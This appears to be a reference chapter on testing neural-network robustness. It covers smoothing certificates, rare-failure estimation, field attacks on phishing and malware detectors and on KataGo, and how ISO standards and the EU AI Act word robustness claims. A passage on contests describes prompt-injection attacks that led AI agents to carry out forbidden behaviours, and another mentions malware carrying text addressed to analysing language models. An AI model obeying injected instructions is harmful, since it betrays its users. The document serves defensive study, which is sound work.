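Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. They chose a confidence level that allows a wrong certificate at most once in a thousand. Larger radii quickly become impractical. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, and reaching 2.5 would take about 24 million copies, or more than seven hours per image on the same card.

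Their ImageNet results from 2019 show the trade with accuracy:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Smoothing was then the only certified defence that worked on full-size photographs. Its guarantee applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover anyone who runs the underlying network once, without the noise. In daily use, the classifier also takes far fewer votes, perhaps 100, and declines to answer when the result is too close. An attacker who only needs the classifier to decline can exploit this by choosing a change, within the certified radius, that brings the top two classes almost level.

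### What a clean random sample shows

The estimate inside smoothing rests on a piece of statistics that applies to any random test. Suppose a share p of the inputs in a ball cause failures, and a tester draws n of them independently at random. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

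(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a share p of inputs causes failures, the chance that n random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 random inputs without a failure, the failure share is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

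The bound on the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs in the ball, so even a low bound can allow a vast number of failures. The MNIST ball contains about 10¹³³⁹ images, so a bound of 0.03% allows about 10¹³³⁵ failures. The bound from a billion draws without a failure would still allow about 10¹³³⁰.

Katz and colleagues mention that engineers had already tested the aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but point out that such tests cannot prove that a network with a continuous range of inputs has no faults. If none of the encounters failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below two in a million for encounters like the simulated ones.

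The verification competitions show how often a search that finds no counterexample has missed one. SobolBox samples a network at evenly spread points, refines the most extreme outputs, and can declare an instance safe if no output breaks the rule being checked. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, it declared 795 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier instances safe. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 647 of the same 1,080, so at least 362 of the safe verdicts conflict with a counterexample. These networks have only 30 inputs, and sampling gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

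### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling needs about 1/p draws to see one failure, so it cannot measure a rate of one in a trillion. Multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, replaces one very rare event with a chain of common ones:

1. Draw 1,000 random points in the ball and measure how close each comes to changing the model's answer.
2. Keep the closest 100, and record the distance of the worst of them as a level.
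3. Copy these points back up to 1,000, and move every copy by small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the ball or falls back behind the level.
4. Repeat with the new points until at least a tenth of them are real failures.

Each round covers about a tenth of the region before it, so the failure rate for the whole region is estimated by multiplying these shares by the share of final points that fail. If three rounds keep a tenth each and 40% of the final points fail, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%.

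Random changes of 0.1 per pixel alter the answer of the 784-pixel classifier from the start of this reference in roughly one case in 10⁴⁸. Splitting would need about 48 rounds to estimate that rate. With 1,000 points taking 20 steps each in each round, it would run the classifier about a million times.

That classifier is an easy case because every step towards the boundary leads to more failures. In a deep network, the copies may gather in one part of the ball and miss an isolated pocket of failures. The estimate is then too low, with no sign of the error. Cohen and colleagues considered using the technique for their own estimates but decided against it because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee of being right with high probability.

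### Random draws and chosen inputs

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate doesn't show that a classifier can withstand attack, because the rate is an average over the ball and an attacker needs only one failing point in it. The 784-pixel classifier has a failure rate of one in 10⁴⁸, which engineers would accept for a bridge or an aircraft engine, yet a single gradient step defeats it.

A short inequality shows when the average still helps. Let p be the failure share under random choice, and suppose the attacker makes no input more than M times as likely as the random draw does. Then

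chance that the attack succeeds ≤ M · p

For accidental damage such as sensor noise or a dirty lens, M is small if the tester has modelled the noise well, and a low p is then reassuring. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats robustness to random corruption and to deliberate attacks as separate properties with separate methods. An attacker who can submit any image in the MNIST ball may put all the probability on one of them. M is then about 10¹³³⁹, which is too large for the bound to be useful at any failure rate that anyone could measure.

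Smoothing turns a failure rate into a guarantee, but only by changing the classifier. The defender adds fresh noise after the attacker chooses the image, so the attacker never controls the exact input that reaches the network. Without that noise, a low failure rate protects only against attackers who have to guess. If p is 0.03%, an attacker who submits 1,000 random variations has about a 26% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 variations raise the chance to 95%. Limiting the number of attempts would help against this attacker, but much less against one who uses each answer to choose the next input.

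## Attacks on systems in use

Few attacks on deployed models are on record, because companies rarely publish them and a successful attack may go unnoticed. Most recorded attacks use plainly visible changes to the input, far larger than the small changes used in research tests.

### Phishing pages

At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry said that "real attackers guess". To check this, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They found no evidence of a real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

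*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* uses data from a security company's working detector for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found decades-old tricks. The paper's project page has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

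This sample is poorly suited to finding gradient attacks because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A strong attack can produce a confident wrong answer, as with the panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon, and a page like that would never have reached the experts. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the group concludes in its slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese's group for this and adds no incident data.

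Ji, Lee and colleagues avoided the selection problem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025) by running research detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages. They reviewed 1,000 misses by hand for each of six detectors. For the four that rely on logos, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo, an outdated one, new colours or added text. In the remaining misses, the logo looked much like the genuine one.

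The collection contains only reported pages. Whoever made them was probably trying to fool people and commercial filters, and may never have heard of these research models. An outdated logo could be the result of carelessness.

Ji's group also altered the logos on the real pages of 110 brands and paired the results with lookalike web addresses. One of the detectors, Phishpedia, caught these shares:

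| Change to the logo | Pages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Small pixel changes found by PGD | 58.3% |
| Different font | 34.7% |
| Blurring | 32.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% |

Small pixel changes made with PGD lower detection by nine points, while deleting the logo lowers it by 56. A developer who tested only the pixel changes would have underestimated how much an attack can reduce detection.

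Attackers usually face more than a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The verdict is also not immediate, so attackers can't easily use it to guide a search. One of the co-authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so this is partly a company's account of its own product.

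### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said that they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Their descriptions were less dramatic:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning (tampering with training data) | 2 |
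| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One evasion report concerned job applicants who sent spam to optimise their search. The other two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In another example, reported under a different question, users of one service had tested comments by trial and error to learn what set off its abuse and spam filters, then shared the results with others.

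The survey could be wrong in either direction. Grosse's group recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit of adversarial attacks, which may have attracted people interested in the subject. Some people declined because they thought they knew too little or that the topic was irrelevant to them, and one did so because of confidentiality.

Grosse and colleagues list earlier, smaller studies: interviews with 22 organisations, another 15 interviews with practitioners, and a study with 83 participants. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Comissoneru, Swann and Xia interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. A low number of reported attacks from such organisations is therefore weak evidence that few took place.

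### A commercial malware detector

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to score each program as harmful or harmless. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that the product was strongly biased in favour of one video game. When the researchers appended certain strings from the game to malicious files, without rewriting the malware itself, the product accepted most of the files. According to SecurityWeek, many scores rose from about −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless).

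The reported success rates differ. SecurityWeek gives over 83% of 384 files, while Skylight's own summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives close to 90%. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives about 85%, but reports that Cylance achieved only 50% in internal tests. Both companies had an interest in the number, and Skylight was publicising a discovery. Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal, said that it defeated one component in certain circumstances, and called machine learning the most effective approach to stopping malware.

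BlackBerry added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about software flaws, expected these changes to stop the strings Skylight had used from working. But it judged that similar attacks using the remaining features were almost certainly still possible.

A small-ball test on the file's bytes could not have included this attack, because every file in such a ball has the same length and appending text makes the file longer. Most small changes to a program's bytes would also risk breaking it. A ball around the features the model extracts would have to be wide enough to allow large changes in the relevant ones. Gradients might still have exposed the model's dependence on those features. The CERT Coordination Center advised security firms to test with CleverHans and similar toolkits.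 DeepXplore's rule for Android apps, which allows additions but no deletions, comes closer to Skylight's attack.

Measuring neuron coverage would probably not have revealed the problem. The game's files contain the same strings, so a test set that included the game could activate the neurons that respond to them. Coverage could then be complete even if no test combined the strings with malicious code.

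Skylight found this weakness in a research project, and the CERT notice mentions no criminal use. Collections of incidents contain many such cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed examples drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and it was unclear who would want to carry them out in earnest.

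At least one later attempt came from outside research. According to Check Point Research, an anonymous user uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, in June 2025. The sample contained text addressed to any language model analysing it. The upload shows that a malware author had the idea, but not that it works. A ball around an ordinary program would not contain this sample either.

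### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other opponent.

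The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked it with a fixed rule about passing, and the attack then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it exploited an unrelated weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

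Amateurs could beat the program that used the ring attack, so the attack did not depend on playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the program's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and they later raised the share. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on later versions of KataGo and on two defences of their own. In the table, "search" is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. All the attacks shown use rings.

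| Defending program | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
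| A new program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. These rates can't be used to rank the programs, because each attacker received a different amount of training. They show that a program could beat every attack it had trained on and still lose to the next one. The new rings looked only slightly different from the old ones to a person. The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings: it gave away two stones for no reason. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at a search of 512.

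Retraining did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at a search of 512, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng's group found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and later ones may do better.

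Tseng and colleagues note that robustness in a ball has no obvious equivalent in Go. The nearest thing is an experiment, described by Wang and colleagues, in which Lan and others added two moves that hardly affected who was winning. KataGo then played poorly if its search was below 50 visits. Even if KataGo had passed that test with a deeper search, the result would not have shown that it could resist the ring attack, because an ordinary position with two extra stones rarely contains a large ring.

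The choice of seeds matters more here than the size of the ball. Wang's group compared ring positions with positions in which a single changed stone broke the ring. A few channels (the outputs of single filters) in one layer reacted very differently to the two, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. A one-stone test might therefore have exposed the fault if its seeds had included a ring position. A coverage score would have helped little, because a few channels out of thousands barely affect it and those channels may well activate in ordinary games too.

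Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily for play and study since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Public contests

Contests record attacks that companies would normally keep private, but their rules influence which attacks people try. A 2021 phishing contest asked teams to get past a detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit. Scoring by queries rewards slow, careful thought because the hours of work don't count.

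Recent contests target AI agents, language models that use tools such as browsers and email. Many of the attacks are prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) presents a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks from one contest, covering 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour. In replays of these attacks on 19 models, most agents carried out nearly every forbidden behaviour within about 10 to 100 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) presents a later collection of 2,679 attacks across 41 behaviours in tool use, coding and computer use.

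Neither benchmark shows how often people chose each tactic. The 2025 organisers kept at most five attacks for each pairing of model and behaviour, and the 2026 organisers at most nine, after removing duplicates, so a trick that a thousand people used may count no more than one that a single person used. Both collections also leave out failed attempts. The 2026 organisers withhold most of the attack texts from the public but shared the full data with the British and American government institutes that test AI.

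Prizes can also distort the record of attacks. In the contest behind *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the shortest successful prompt for each challenge earned $200, and competitors scored only if the agent also finished its user's task. These rules favour short attacks that don't disrupt the agent's normal work. A criminal has no reason to keep a prompt short and may not care whether the user's task gets done. Criminals also risk prosecution, which competitors do not.

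### Why rare attacks may still matter

Attackers may prefer simple tricks because they are enough. Suppose that removing a logo costs a phisher $1 per page and works half the time, so each success costs $2. A search for small pixel changes costs $10 per page and works 80% of the time, so each success costs $12.50. A sensible phisher removes the logo. If the defender then improves the detector until logo removal works only 5% of the time, each success costs $20 and the pixel search becomes cheaper. The detector was equally vulnerable to the pixel search throughout, but field records would contain no pixel attacks before the improvement and many after it.

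The real cost of attacks is mostly unknown. Apruzzese's group found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. Automated search can need few queries, however. *Raze to the ground* (2023) reports an algorithm that badly degraded leading phishing detectors with 30 queries by changing a page's code without altering its appearance or function. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that malware authors could also search without gradients, as Square Attack does on images.

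An attack that takes a lot of work to find can be easy to reuse. Training the ring attacker, which beats the Go program KataGo, took about 2,200 GPU-days, but a person could then apply its method by hand. Skylight had to reverse-engineer Cylance's antivirus product to find strings that made it classify malware as safe, but attackers with little skill could then have reused them. An incident report would describe either attack as a simple manual trick and might not mention the work needed to find it.

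It still makes sense for defenders with limited budgets to deal with common attacks first, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend. But real attacks may already include small changes. Ji and colleagues studied 206 phishing pages that Phishpedia missed and whose logos closely resembled the real ones. For 190 of them, the similarity score was between 0.6 and the detection threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be adjusting logos to stay below the threshold. The scores are weak evidence for this, because any page missed this way must score below the threshold, whether or not anyone intended it.

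## How standards, laws and research papers word robustness claims

Buyers and regulators rarely see the attacks that a developer ran, only a statement about the result. The wording of that statement determines whether anyone can check it. The usual definition of robustness, which a survey by Wang and colleagues found in several standards, is how well an AI system maintains its performance under any conditions. No finite set of tests could confirm that a system is robust in this sense, and a single failure would show that it isn't.

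### Coverage in the testing standards

Three years after DeepXplore, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) included neuron coverage in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based systems. The chapter that covers it also lists threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. ISO uses technical reports for background, such as the state of the art.

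The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, found that the report describes each measure in a couple of sentences without explaining how valid it is. It also found that the report describes adversarial attacks without explaining how to test a system against them. Johner concluded that auditors should not request the report. The institute has its own guidelines to promote, but one of its complaints is easy to check. The report counts a neuron as active when its output is above zero. A sigmoid neuron's output is always above zero, so a single blank image would cover 100% of a network built from such neurons.

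The report also defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a small change to a working example that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. This definition excludes the strings that Skylight appended to malware and any wrong answer that the model gives with low confidence.

ISO (2025) returned to the subject in ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a specification that does contain requirements. Testers must follow ISO's general rules for test processes and documentation, and they choose their tests from a risk assessment. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and then pick a suitable test, with a coverage measure if one applies. A tester who reports neuron coverage under this scheme therefore needs to identify a risk that it addresses. It would be reasonable to cite the risk that the test photographs are too alike, but not the risk that someone may attack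 the model, because coverage is only weakly related to failures under attack. In June 2026, ISO still listed the older report as published.

### Proofs and statistics in the 24029 series

ISO's series on the robustness of neural networks begins with a technical report that gives an overview of methods (ISO, 2021). Part 2 covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs (ISO, 2023). A developer who wants to prove that a network's answer stays the same must define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. The developer thus has to declare an attack set, but it may be very small. One such set is all rotations of a correctly labelled car picture by up to 5 degrees, which should also get the label "car". The standard warns that such a guarantee does not extend to other pictures. It also allows two networks to be compared only if they perform the same task and the proofs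 concern the same inputs and the same objective.

Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025, and by June 2026 it had closed the voting but not published the final standard. Under the draft, developers must set and justify a pass threshold before the assessment, which stops them from choosing one that their model happens to meet. They must also document any tool or algorithm used to select, generate or alter the test data, but the draft does not mention neuron coverage.

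The draft's advice on measuring robustness to deliberate attacks takes up two sentences. It says testers can compute the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under a fixed maximum change, using methods such as the fast gradient sign method or PGD. It doesn't set the size of the change or the number of steps, and it doesn't require an adaptive attack. These choices can change the result. For one defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined, the designers' ten-step attack caused errors on 52% of images, while the strongest later attack caused errors on all of them, with the same network and the same maximum change. If the developer had set a maximum error rate of, say, 60% in advance, the network would have passed with the first attack and failed with the second, and both tests could have followed the draft.

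The draft also suggests treating low entropy across a model's predictions as a sign of robustness. This is plainly unsafe where attacks are concerned, because a successful attack can lower the entropy and so make the model look more robust. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, and it is low when the model is confident. GoogLeNet labelled the original panda photograph correctly with 57.7% confidence, so the entropy was at least 0.68. It labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, so with 1,000 classes the entropy was at most 0.09.

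### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires systems classed as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article covers errors and faults under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas ISO's draft counts resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness. A company could therefore call a product robust in the Act's sense without testing it against attacks, and a buyer used to the research literature could easily assume that it had resisted them. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to bring the legal terms closer to the technical ones.

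The Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This definition doesn't require a seed input or a small change, so it includes stickers on road signs and text appended to malware. It is much closer to the set of feasible attacks than ISO's definitions are. But the article doesn't specify particular attacks, a search budget or a coverage level, and it requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate". On measurement methods, it directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks.

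These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws listed in another. Most systems on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for its changes.

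Those standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for separate specifications on robustness and on cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. Companies that follow a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers. The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and did not yet have harmonised status.

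The robustness standard is harder to trace. An older list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, titles prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness". The site's 2026 list assigns that number to a draft on transparency, so older references to prEN 18229-2 now lead to the wrong subject.

The first editions may also be published with known faults. CEN and CENELEC said in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final vote on a draft if the comment stage went well, and deal with the comments in the next version. Even if a reviewer pointed out that a draft set no minimum search budget, the first edition could still be published without one.

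### The parts of a checkable claim

Researchers met the same problem in their own papers. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that every defence needs a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Without one, they wrote, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. Together with the later re-evaluations and ISO's draft, their advice suggests eight things that a claim should state:

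- the model version, including its numerical precision, since moving a network to other hardware can change its answers
- the seeds, with their number and how the testers chose them
- the declared attack set
- the oracle, and which errors count (a malware detector's developer may care only about malware that passes as harmless)
- what the attacker knows, such as the weights, the scores or only the final answer
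- the search method and its budget in steps, restarts, queries or hours
- the result and its uncertainty
- what the testers left out

Carlini's group follow an old rule of cryptography, which is that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep only small secrets, like an encryption key, that are easy to replace and that the attacker can't work out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets this standard, but a single random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

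The result also needs a named measure. Carlini and colleagues give two common ones:

average over seeds of [ max L(f(x′), y), for all x′ within distance ε of x ]

average over seeds of [ min D(x, x′), for all x′ that the model gets wrong ]

The first measure takes the worst loss L inside each ball, though papers often report the corresponding accuracy instead. The second takes the distance D to the nearest adversarial input. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose the nearest adversarial inputs to three seeds are at distances 1, 1 and 10 for model A, and at 3, 3 and 3 for model B. Model A has the larger average distance, 4 against 3, but within a radius of 2 it withstands attack at only one seed, while model B withstands attack at all three. A paper that reported only the average distance would rank model A higher, even though it is easier to attack at two of the three seeds.

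For chatbots, the declared attack set is the hardest part to write, because developers usually put no limit on prompts. ISO's 42119 series has separate documents on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and on systems that generate text from prompts.

### One claim rewritten

"The model is robust, with 100% neuron coverage" gives a result but none of the other seven parts. Suppose that it describes a road-sign classifier. All the numbers in this example are invented. The testers use version 4.1 in 32-bit arithmetic, with 1,000 photographs drawn at random from a larger collection. The model labels 940 of them correctly, and an altered photograph keeps the label of its original. The claim then becomes four statements:

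1. Coverage run: on the 1,000 photographs and 3,000 brighter or darker copies, each of the network's 5,000 convolution filters had an average output above 0.75 at least once. The count leaves out the fully connected layers.
2. Attack run: AutoAttack, with its standard settings and full access to the weights, could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. It caused errors on 310 of the 940 photographs.
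3. Certificate: for changes of up to 2 levels, a verifier with 100 seconds per photograph proved 410 of the 940 safe, found adversarial inputs for 150 and left 380 undecided.
4. Random sample: the testers picked one of the 940 photographs at random and added random noise of up to 8 levels to each colour value. They did this 10,000 times, and the model made no errors.

The coverage run shows that the tests made every counted filter respond at least once. It doesn't show how many of the 4,000 images the model labelled correctly.

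The attack run shows that accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 63% on these photographs. An estimate for the larger collection has a margin of error of about three points either way, because the photographs are only a sample of it. That margin doesn't account for adversarial inputs that AutoAttack missed. A better attack could lower accuracy far below 60%, and no standard formula gives a margin for that.

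The certificate shows that between 41% and 79% of the 1,000 photographs are safe against changes of up to 2 levels, provided that the verifier is correct and accounts for rounding. It gives no guarantee for changes of 3 levels. The verifier's 150 adversarial inputs also fall within the attack run's larger limit on changes, so if any of them belong to photographs that AutoAttack failed to break, the 63% figure must be lowered.

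The random sample shows, with 95% confidence, that the average failure rate is at most about 0.03% for this kind of noise on these photographs. But the attack run found adversarial inputs for a third of those photographs, using changes of the same maximum size. A buyer who saw only the random sample would greatly overestimate the model's robustness to attack.

A fifth statement should list what the testers left out, such as stickers, snow and signs seen from the side. A company worried that nobody will read all this can publish a short version, such as "Changes of at most 8 levels per colour value fool version 4.1 on at least 31% of our test photographs." This omits several parts, but an outsider with the model and the photographs can check it.

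### Whether coverage should be a pass mark

Developers have good reasons to record coverage figures. The simpler coverage criteria take little computation and need no labels, and a drop in coverage can reveal a problem with the tests. If a network's test photographs activated 70% of its neurons last year and this year's activate 40%, developers should check whether the new photographs all show the same stretch of road.

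One can also argue for a required level of coverage. Kim and colleagues cite a textbook that defines a coverage criterion as a rule that places specific, complete and unambiguous requirements on a set of tests. Developers can then set a goal and know when they have reached it, and a fixed minimum would at least make it clear if a team had run only ten tests.

The comparison with ordinary software fails when a test set scores below the pass mark, because developers can seldom tell from a neuron that never became active which behaviour the tests missed. In ordinary software, a programmer can read a line of code that no test has run and write a test for it. A pass mark also rewards developers for raising the score, which they can easily do without finding any failures, by lowering the activation threshold or leaving out layers that are hard to activate.

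A regulator could stop those tricks by fixing the threshold and the list of neurons. That would not stop an attack like the one Shenao Yan's group built, which caused errors almost every time while hardly changing coverage. Developers can also game a pass mark for accuracy under attack by choosing a weak attack, but an outsider can disprove the claimed accuracy by running a stronger one. No adversarial input can disprove a claim of 100% neuron coverage.
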